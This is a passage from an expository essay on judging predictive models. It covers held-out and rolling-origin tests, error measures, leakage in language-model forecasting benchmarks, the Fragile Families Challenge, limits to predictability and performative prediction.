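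A successful forecast also wouldn't show how the drug works. Suppose the doctors believe that it reduces inflammation, when it actually prevents blood clots. Both explanations fit 175 deaths equally well. They would lead to different forecasts if the hospital also began giving every patient a standard anti-clotting drug, because a new drug that works by preventing clots would then have fewer clots to prevent.

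## Whether a test on held-out data can stand in for forecasting

The hospital would have to treat everyone and wait a year to find out which of its two models forecasts deaths better. Most researchers can't wait that long for every model they build, so they test their models on held-out cases instead. Such a test is a good guide to future accuracy if the held-out cases resemble future ones and the model gets no more information about them than it will have in real use.

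### Four ways to run the test

Suppose an analyst has ten years of monthly airfares and wants to forecast next month's. She could pick 24 of the 120 months at random, fit a model to the other 96 and predict the 24. Or she could use cross-validation with five random groups of months, so that every month gets tested once. In both designs, the model may use fares from March and May to predict April's, but someone forecasting April's fares wouldn't have May's yet.

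A third option is to test only on later months. She fits the model to the first eight years and forecasts the next month. Then she adds that month to the data, refits the model, forecasts the month after, and so on. Forecasters call this a rolling-origin test because the date they forecast from keeps moving. Finally, she could publish her forecast for next month and wait for the actual figure.

| Design | What she has to assume about the cases to come |
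|---|---|
| Random split | They come from the same population as her sample |
| Cross-validation | The same |
| Rolling origin | Conditions will change no more than they did during the test period |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Later cases will resemble the ones she has already forecast |

Rolling-origin tests show how well a model performs only under the changes that occurred during the test period. Two years of monthly tests during an economic boom give 24 errors, all from the same boom. Registered forecasts have the same limit, because the forecaster can score them only after the outcomes have occurred. Their advantage is that nobody could have known the outcomes when the forecasts were registered, and the forecaster can't quietly drop the ones that went badly.

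All of these tests lose value if researchers reuse them. If 20 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will typically get about 59 right. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers who try many models on the same held-out data can grossly overstate accuracy. When data are plentiful, they recommend a three-way split, with one set for fitting models, another for choosing between them, and a third that researchers use only once.

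### Measures of error

For numerical predictions, researchers usually average either the sizes of the errors, ignoring sign, or their squares. They often take the square root of the average squared error to return to the original units, which gives the root mean squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A forecaster who is off by 1, 1, 1 and 9 has an average absolute error of 3 and a root mean squared error of 4.6. One who is off by 4 every time scores 4 on both, which is worse than the first forecaster on absolute error but better on root mean squared error.

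A scaled error is a model's average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, such as "the same as last month". A value below 1 means the model is more accurate than the naive forecast over the same period.

For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Like the logarithmic score, it rewards honest probabilities, but a single penalty can't exceed 1.

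Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who always says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.0475. That looks much better than a score of 0.15 on questions close to a coin toss, but the 0.15 takes far more skill.

Calibration can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave choosing a pope from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks poor because one in five of her favourites won, rather than the one in ten she forecast. But the second forecast is more useful, and it has a better (lower) average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

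When forecasters give ranges, researchers check their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For 95% intervals, coverage should be about 95%.

The choice of measure produced the opposite verdicts in Hofman and colleagues' reanalysis of Twitter data. Their model predicted how widely a post would spread from how widely its author's earlier posts had spread. It did well when measured by AUC on a subset of posts and poorly when measured by R² on all of them. AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases. Suppose four posts get 1, 2, 3 and 100 shares and a model predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ranking is perfect, so AUC is 1 whatever cutoff separates success from failure. But R² is −0.28, lower than the 0 from predicting the average for every post. One could use this model to choose which post to promote, but not to plan for traffic, because it greatly underestimates the most shared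 post.

They also distinguish predictions made before a post appears from "peeking", or watching the post spread for a while before predicting how far it will go. Peeking makes predictions much more accurate. It is legitimate for someone who wants to spot popular posts early, as it was for the dealer halfway through an auction. But that accuracy is not evidence that anyone could have picked the popular posts before they appeared.

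### Airfares and the price of oil

A test can overstate accuracy even if the analyst keeps the months in order, as Shmueli's example of airfares shows when we put invented numbers to it. Suppose that

Fareₜ = 100 + 2 × Oilₜ + εₜ,

where Oilₜ is the price of oil in month t and εₜ is a chance deviation with a standard deviation of 5. The analyst knows the coefficients exactly. She tests the model on later months, entering each month's actual oil price, and finds a root mean squared error of 5.

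To forecast next month's fare, she first has to forecast next month's oil price. If her oil forecasts are typically off by 10, and those errors have nothing to do with ε, the variance of her error is

2² × 10² + 5² = 425.

Her typical error is therefore √425, or about 20.6, four times what the test showed.

In real use, the model barely improves on a naive forecast. Suppose the best forecast of next month's oil price is this month's. Someone who ignores oil and predicts that fares will stay the same then has a typical error of √(425 + 25), or about 21.2. The model's error appeared to be 24% of that in the test, but it is 97% in real use.

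If she trusts the test result, she will also give 95% intervals of about ±9.8, which will contain only about 37% of fares.

An airline that wants to know what fares to expect at several possible oil prices can use the error of 5, provided that the relationship holds at those prices. But it is a mistake to report it as the error of a forecast. To measure forecast error, the test has to give the model, at each step, only the figures that were available on that date. This excludes data revised later and, in another of Shmueli's examples, centred moving averages, since an average for June that includes July contains data from the month being forecast.

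### Leakage

Testing with the actual oil prices is a form of leakage, because a forecaster would not have them. Leakage can also happen before anyone fits a model, for instance if researchers use the test cases when filling in missing values. A predictor may also be a consequence of the outcome. A model that predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs will do very well on held-out patients but be no help in finding people who have not been diagnosed.

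*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveys earlier reviews, which reported leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Someone had already found the error in each of these papers, so the survey shows that leakage occurs in many fields but doesn't measure what share of papers have it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, an older method for yes-or-no outcomes. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, attributes every one of these results to leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than regressions designed decades earlier. No reader could have found the errors from the papers alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan want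 researchers to fill in a standard form justifying each claim that the test data were separate.

### Later patients

Even without leakage, a random split can hide drift, which is change over time in the relationships a model has learned. Bradley Efron gave an example in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), using data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. When he divided the men at random, trained an ensemble of decision trees on half and tested it on the rest, it misclassified only 2% of them. When he instead trained it on the men with lower identification numbers, who had probably joined the study earlier, and tested it on those with higher ones, it misclassified 24%.

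Both figures come from held-out men in the same study. The first measures how well the model does on men drawn from the same mixture of early and late recruits as the men it was fitted to. The second is closer to the situation of a clinic that wanted to use the test on its next patients. Something presumably changed during the study, perhaps the laboratory equipment or the kind of men recruited, and the random split gave the model examples from both before and after the change.

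A social or economic forecast may change the outcome it predicts. A central bank that forecasts a rise in house prices may raise interest rates in response, which would keep prices below the forecast. Testing the bank's model on years when nobody acted on its forecasts would not reveal this error.

### Forty years of forecasting competitions

In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a comparison of forecasting methods to the Royal Statistical Society. They found that simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than the sophisticated Box–Jenkins method, and that combining several methods worked better than using any one of them. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. Box–Jenkins models, also called ARIMA, describe how each value depends on earlier values and earlier errors.

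Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) recall in *Forecasting in social settings* that some statisticians thought theory should count for more than such comparisons. One of them, Priestley, urged the audience to "resist the temptation to read too much into the results". In theory, the correct model should forecast best if the future is like the past, but this leaves out the error in estimating its coefficients.

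Makridakis answered with open competitions. The organizers gave competitors the earlier part of each time series and kept the later part to score the forecasts. These were not forecasts in the strict sense, because the outcomes already existed. But the organizers concealed what the series were, which made the outcomes hard to look up.

Makridakis and colleagues later ran the leading methods on the data from three of these competitions, M1 (1982), M3 (2000) and M4 (2018). The scaled errors are all above 1 because competitors had to forecast many periods ahead, while their errors are divided by the naive method's error one period ahead.

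| Method | M1, average percentage error | M1, scaled error | M3, scaled error | M4, scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 21.9% | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 17.0% | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| ARIMA | 18.9% | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Average of ARIMA and a wider family of smoothing models | 17.4% | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| FFORMA, a weighted combination of methods | 15.9% | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

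The finding about combinations has held up well. The one about ARIMA has not. By scaled error, ARIMA now beats simple smoothing on all three sets of data, though it still loses on M1 by percentage error. The main reason is that researchers found better ways of choosing which ARIMA model to use. So Priestley had a point, since the 1979 results were partly about how people applied the method at the time. (The comparison probably flatters recent methods a little, because their developers had long had the M1 and M3 data to practise on.)

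Machine learning did badly in the early competitions. On 1,045 of the monthly M3 series, the best machine learning method was less accurate than the worst statistical one. In M4, most machine learning methods were less accurate than repeating the last value, adjusted for seasonality. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that the series, with a few hundred values at most, were too short for models with so many parameters, and noted that Amazon was already doing well by training one network on the sales of many related products. In 2020, however, machine learning methods won the next competition, M5, which used Walmart's daily sales.

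The competitions also exposed a fault in statistical models' prediction intervals that a comparison of average errors would miss. On the M1 and M3 data, the 95% intervals covered as little as 76.8% of the outcomes, and never more than 95%. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to the calculation, which assumes that the model is correct, usually ignores the error in estimating the coefficients, and assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. FFORMA's intervals covered 94.5% on average, because its designers chose the weights partly to get the coverage right.

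Wider intervals improve coverage, so forecasters need a score that also penalizes width. Winkler's score for a 95% interval, where lower is better, is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a fare turns out 20 above the airfare analyst's forecast, her ±9.8 interval scores 19.6 + 40 × 10.2, or about 428. An interval of ±40.4, which accurately reflects the uncertainty, scores only 80.8.

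### Asking language models about the past

Held-out tests have become much harder to run since the competitions began, because some forecasters are now language models. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet and can often search the rest. Researchers who want to know quickly how well it forecasts can test it on events that have already happened and instruct it to use only what people knew beforehand, but they can't easily remove the later information.

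Some of that knowledge is in the model. Developers publish a cutoff date for its training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the model contains no later information. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October.

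Web searches can also leak later information into a test. A web page can change while keeping its original date, so an article previewing a match may later contain the score. Search rankings can reflect later events even when the pages are unaltered. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

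The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 might include this question in a test because the answer was known by then. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had died. A model that is given the test's date can therefore infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of one set of test questions and at least 10% of another.

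They did not show how much such leaks had inflated published scores. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured this for searches. In September 2026, they collected 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. Every two days they saved the results from four search services. After the events, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, using the services' own filters to exclude pages published after the forecast date.

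| Search results given to the model | Questions whose answer the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the outcome (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made all of these forecasts. The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, such as a review score that had already passed the question's threshold. With leaked results, the model appeared far better than the market, whose prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions. With only saved results, it and three other models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, all worse than the market.

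*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, reports that several papers claiming language models beat the best human forecasters rely on questions that had already been resolved. The reviewers distrust those claims because of leakage. Tao and colleagues' figures support their distrust, since the leaks changed the score by several times the difference between models.

### Live tests

The obvious solution is to ask about things that haven't happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) does this continuously, using "market" questions from forecasting platforms and "dataset" questions generated from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, points out that training data can't contain the answers, because they don't exist yet.

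The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from that median. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above it on market questions.

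Comparing the latest models with superforecasters still involves some extrapolation, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the two groups had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that its people worked largely alone in 2024 and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the 2024 baseline becomes less reliable with time.

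A separate series of tournaments avoids this problem by giving people and machines the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. The evidence supports at least rough equality. Tao and colleagues' weaker results came from general-purpose models reading a fixed set of search results, while the top entrants to ForecastBench are often specialized systems that combine several models.

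It's less clear how the machines get these scores. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 ForecastBench entrants did worse on market questions than the price they were given, and that no entrant reliably beat it after allowing for the number tested. The superforecasters' median didn't meet this demanding standard either. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast if all one wants is an accurate probability. But many people want forecasts of things that no market covers, and a score earned by copying is poor evidence that a model can provide them.

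Even in a live test, the cases tested may not resemble the cases to come. In an early version of ForecastBench, half of the questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. He also notes that the best forecasters, human and machine, keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

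### The cost of waiting

Live tests are slow. A new system must wait 50 days to enter ForecastBench's main ranking, and a question about the next decade takes a decade to score. Developers who want to compare ten versions of a model this week have to use questions whose answers are already known.

Their effective sample size is also smaller than the number of questions, because many questions may depend on the same event. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who forecasts as if a particular party were certain to win gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. Her expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but half the time she will rank first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top-ranked forecaster among many may therefore have got there through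 a lucky bet. They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, which takes longer still.

Finally, nobody can repeat a live test. If a system did badly in June, its developers can't rerun June with an improved version. Tao and colleagues saved their search results so that researchers could compare two models, or two ways of keeping notes, on the same evidence after the outcomes are known. They found that switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of their four models. Competitors in a live test who each do their own searching could easily mistake a better search service for a better model.

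Their method prevents leaks through searching but not through training. A model released after the events may have been trained on text about them, so Tao and colleagues would rank only models released before a set of questions opened. Saved questions therefore go out of date as new models come out, and someone has to keep collecting new ones. The saved search results also can't show what a model would have found by running its own searches.

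Alexander describes another approach, which the Forecasting Research Institute is trying. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can do this as often as they like, and can observe the effect of a choice that the player didn't make. The approach also assumes that skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world.

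### When a random split is enough

A random split needs no assumption about the future when the cases to predict already exist and the tested cases are a random sample of them. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 old scans and pays specialists to label 1,000 chosen at random. It trains a model on 500 of these and tests it on the other 500. If the model gets 4% of the test scans wrong, it will get about 4% of the remaining 9,000 wrong, give or take 2 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to filling in missing survey answers, if the people who answered are a random sample, and to dating the undated letters in an archive, if the dates were lost at random.

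The split has to match how people will use the model. If each patient has several scans and the model has to work on new patients, all of one patient's scans should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model may do well on the test by recognizing the patient.

A random split can also serve as a quick first test for a forecasting model. It is usually easier than real forecasting, so a model that fails it is unlikely to do better on next year's cases, and researchers can drop it without waiting for them. Passing is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how fast conditions are changing. The analyst can estimate this by also testing on later cases, as Efron did. If the two error rates are close, and the later period included the kinds of change she expects, she has some reason to trust the model for next year. If the hospital then replaces its scanner, she will need to test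 the model again on scans from the new machine.

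## What it means when outcomes are hard to predict

A model can do badly on a fair test because it misses something important, or because the outcome depends on chance events that nobody could have foreseen. Only the first reason counts against the explanation behind the model. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how well the best possible model would do, which they seldom know.

### Skill world and luck world

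Hofman and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds in which a few books, songs or Twitter posts become hugely successful and most do not. In "skill world", success depends almost entirely on an item's quality, although quality may be hard to measure. In "luck world", quality matters very little. A perfect model would predict success almost exactly in skill world, but in luck world it would do little better than predicting average success for every item.

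Suppose a model of book sales has an R² of 0.09. If quality accounts for 90% of the variation in sales, the model has captured only a tenth of the predictable variation, and researchers should look for better measures or missing causes. If quality accounts for 10%, the model has captured nine-tenths, and little predictable variation remains. Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers in the second situation might do better to work on interventions that don't need accurate predictions.

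Luck can also be part of the explanation. Narayanan and Salganik point out that a book or film that does well early on gets more attention, which brings more success, so small accidental differences can grow into large ones. If bestsellers arise this way, a correct theory of them would imply that nobody can reliably pick them in advance.

Researchers know the rough limit of predictability for a few outcomes. According to *As good as it gets?*, a paper on estimating the best attainable performance, the atmosphere's chaotic behaviour makes it virtually impossible to predict the weather more than two weeks ahead. Hofman and colleagues say the limit is unknown for most social outcomes. Narayanan and Salganik recall first discussing the results of a large contest to predict how children's lives turn out. Salganik was surprised by how low the R² values were, which confused Narayanan because he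 had no idea what values to expect.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report on that contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The contest used data from a study that has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, tested the children and visited their homes. More than 750 journal articles had already used the data.

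The organizers gave competitors 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. They also released six outcomes from the interviews at age 15 for half of the families. Competitors had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. They could check their progress on some of those families, but the organizers kept the rest hidden until the end. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

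Salganik and Edin's slides *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (2024) give the best result for each outcome. The last column converts R² into the reduction in typical (root mean squared) error compared with predicting the average for every family.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best held-out R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship, such as unpaid bills | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's school grades | 0.19 | 10% |
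| Child's "grit", or perseverance | 0.05–0.06 | About 3% |
| Eviction from the home | 0.05–0.06 | About 3% |
| Job training for the child's main carer | 0.05–0.06 | About 3% |
| Main carer laid off from work | 0.03 | 1.5% |

The best models predicted only slightly better than a simple regression with four predictors. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. This regression predicted better than many of the teams' models.

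The task was also easier than forecasting, as Salganik and colleagues acknowledge. Competitors could learn from other children's outcomes at age 15, which nobody would have had when the children were 9.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. All the teams did well on many of the same families and badly on a few others, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or low grades. One team's poor technique is therefore unlikely to explain the errors. But every team had the same variables and the same limited number of families to learn from, so the errors could reflect the limits of the data rather than luck in the outcomes.

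Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile these results with the hundreds of articles. Perhaps researchers understand children's lives much less than they thought. Perhaps prediction is a poor measure of understanding, which can also come from description or causal inference. Or perhaps researchers' current understanding is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why these outcomes are so hard to predict.

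### Forty families

To find out why the predictions failed, some of the organizers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They focused on school grades, which run from 1 to 4, and deliberately included many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted.

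They divide the expected prediction error into two parts:

E[Y − f̂(X)]² = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[f̂(X) − E(Y | X)]².

The first part, "irreducible error", is the variation in outcomes among people identical on every variable in the data. The second, "learning error", is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for such people. It combines squared bias and estimation variance.

The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One was important events that happened after age 9. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella, but she got 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly, her mother had become depressed, and Bella had begun to struggle at school. Another source was earlier facts that nobody had recorded. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents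 helped her enrol in a better school. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, but she got 3.75.

The third source was imprecise measurement. At age 9, Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the worst of four options on the questionnaire. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her predicted average was 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

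These stories show how a prediction can go wrong, but not how much each source of error contributes. They also explain outcomes after the fact, and other children may have lost a father and kept up their grades. The researchers had someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview, to reduce the risk of interviewers looking for a story that fitted the grades.

Collecting more data would help only to a limited extent. Adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding variables reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, because the model has more to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs to interact, the model would have 500,500 coefficients, while a survey that follows people for years usually has a few thousand participants at most.

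### Whether anyone can know the limit

In principle, researchers can measure irreducible error directly if many people share the same values on every variable. Four yes-or-no variables have only 16 possible combinations, so a large survey would include many people with each one, and the spread of outcomes within each group would give the irreducible error. With 12,942 variables, no two families are likely to match on all of them, so researchers probably can't use this method.

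Even a limit measured in this way applies only to those variables. Yan and Rahal (2024) make this point in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, using Lundberg and colleagues' study as one of their examples. They distinguish "epistemic" error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from "aleatoric" error, the randomness that would remain even with perfect measurements and a perfect model. Researchers can't say how much of today's error is aleatoric because they don't know what data people will be able to collect in future. Yan and Rahal think researchers should describe an outcome as hard to predict with current data and technology rather than as unpredictable.

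Lundberg and colleagues likewise say that a different task would have a different irreducible error. Yan and Rahal add that even rewording the question can change how predictable the outcome is. It is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and easier to predict how she will vote at the next election than at the one after.

A better measure of the outcome can help too. For one term, Charles, another boy in the interviews, took online classes from his basement, where he often played video games instead. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and his grades recovered after his mother made him come upstairs. Averaging his grades over several years would have removed most of this error without any new information about his childhood.

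Yan and Rahal go further and suggest that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict". That is possible, but they give no evidence that it is likely. When Bella was 9, someone forecasting her future grades would have had to foresee her father's death.

### Predicting how long people live

Age at death is hard to predict even with far more cases than the Challenge had. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) linked the 1940 US census to the death records of about 121,000 men born in 1910. They used the men's education, income, race, occupation and other characteristics at about age 30 to predict their age at death, and tested the models on a quarter of the men.

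On average, college graduates lived almost three years longer than men who had only been to elementary school. Yet the best model, an ensemble of several algorithms, had an R² of only 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95. Many graduates died before 70, and many men with little schooling lived past 90.

With data on so many men, learning error was probably small, so a better algorithm would be unlikely to help much. Better predictors might help, because the census had no information on smoking or health and recorded the men's circumstances decades before they died. The result shows that social position in early adulthood is a poor predictor of when a particular man will die, but leaves open how well other information could predict lifespans.

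Savcisens and colleagues used richer records, from Danish registers, and the type of network behind language models to predict which people aged 30 to 60 would die within four years. Their best model scored 0.41 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. Breen and Seltzer call this mixed success, while Yan and Rahal cite the same study among methods that are beginning to allow high accuracy. The score is clearly better than guessing, but part of it comes from knowing people's ages, since older people are more likely to die.

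Some outcomes are easier to predict. Breen and Seltzer cite a 2025 study by Zheng and Cheng that used about 4,000 variables to predict people's social and economic status in midlife and achieved an R² of about 0.5.

### A real effect with a low R²

A three-year gap in life expectancy can coexist with an R² of 0.013 because the two figures measure different things. Suppose half of a population gets a treatment that adds 5 points to a test score, and the scores of the whole population have a standard deviation of 20. The variance due to the treatment is

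0.5 × 0.5 × 5² = 6.25,

and the total variance is 20² = 400, so the treatment accounts for 6.25/400, or about 1.6%, of the variation. Knowing who was treated would reduce the typical error in predicting a score from 20 to 19.8. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen treated person would outscore a randomly chosen untreated one only 57% of the time.

Yet the treatment raises the average by 5 points, a quarter of a standard deviation. If untreated people average 50 and the pass mark is 30, about 15.7% of them fail, compared with 10.4% of treated people. Treating 100,000 more people would prevent about 5,300 failures. A randomized trial with 1,000 people would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 1.25 points, so researchers could be confident that it was real.

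R² also depends on how many people get the treatment, even if the effect on each person is the same 5 points. If only 5% got it, the treatment would account for about 0.3% of the variation, and if everyone did, it would account for none.

Rare events keep R² low for another reason. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half have a 10% risk. A model that predicted every family's risk exactly would have an R² of only 0.028, because the risks don't show which families in each group will be evicted. The best eviction model in the Challenge had a slightly higher R². It may therefore have been useful for deciding which neighbourhoods or groups to help, even though it predicted individual families' outcomes poorly.

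Whether a poor forecast discredits an explanation depends on what the explanation implies. If a child's school career is settled by age 9, it should be possible to predict her grades at 15, so the Challenge is strong evidence against that claim. The claim that the treatment adds 5 points on average doesn't imply that individual outcomes can be predicted. It does imply a difference between group averages, so a trial that found no difference would count heavily against it.

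This supports the second of Salganik and colleagues' three answers, but only for research that estimated such averages well. The Challenge didn't test whether the published articles had done so. Its results do count against anyone who used them to explain why one child did well and another did not.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people believe them and act on them. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of a central bank that forecasts a rise in house prices and then raises interest rates, which keeps prices from rising. They note that astronomers and weather forecasters don't have this problem, since forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

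Suppose house prices will grow by 8% if the bank does nothing. The bank wants growth of 2%, and for each point by which its forecast exceeds that, it raises rates enough to cut growth by half a point. If the forecast is f, growth will be

8 − 0.5(f − 2).

A forecast of 8% leads to growth of 5%. If the forecasters then switch to 5%, the bank does less and growth is 6.5%. If they keep changing the forecast to match the latest growth figure, growth is 5.75%, then about 6.1%, and eventually settles at 6%, where the forecast comes true. If the bank instead cut growth by one and a half points for each point of excess, a forecast of 4.4% would come true, but the same corrections would swing further and further from it.

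In 2020, the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem "performative prediction". A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. If θ stands for a model's settings, they write its error as

E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the cost of an error and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people use that model. In ordinary prediction the distribution doesn't depend on θ. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the data that result from its own use, as the 6% forecast is. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions.

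A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one once its effects are included. Finding the most accurate one requires learning how people respond to predictions, which is a causal question. In 2021, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic worked out conditions under which this is feasible. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner later defined "performative power", a measure of how much a company can change its users' behaviour through its choice of algorithm. A company with a lot of performative power can improve its predictions by steering people instead of learning about them.

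The user of a forecast shouldn't always want the most accurate one, either. In the first version of the housing example, the forecast of 6% leads to growth of 6%, so it is exactly right. The forecast of 8% is three points too high, but it leads to growth of 5%, which is closer to what the bank wanted.

A useful warning can turn out to be false because people act on it. Narayanan and Salganik mention the argument that if people can see an armed conflict coming, one side has a reason to take steps to avoid it. Suppose a forecaster correctly identifies 20 countries that are heading for war, and mediators who heed her warnings prevent 15 of the wars. Only 5 of the warnings will appear to have been right, although all 20 wars would have happened if everyone had ignored her.

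A forecast can cause the harm it predicts. Narayanan and Salganik's example is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate and 20% of the time at a higher one, and the bank charges the higher rate if it forecasts a risk above 15%. Forecasts of 10% and 20% would both turn out to be perfectly calibrated, but the second would cause 100 extra defaults for every 1,000 borrowers.

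The less harmful forecast has the better Brier score here, 0.09 against 0.16 (lower is better), but a more harmful forecast can sometimes score better. If the higher rate caused 95% of the borrowers to default, a forecast of 95% would score 0.0475, lower than either, because the outcome is easy to predict when nearly everyone defaults.

The bank can test how its forecasts affect defaults by charging the ordinary rate to some high-risk applicants chosen at random and comparing their defaults with those of the other high-risk applicants, but nobody can choose at random which wars to prevent. A forecaster can state in advance how likely war is with and without mediation, but only one of the two forecasts will be tested in each country. Mediators may also go first to the countries where war seems most likely, just as the hospital's doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients. Mediation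 could then appear to make war more likely even when it reduces the risk.
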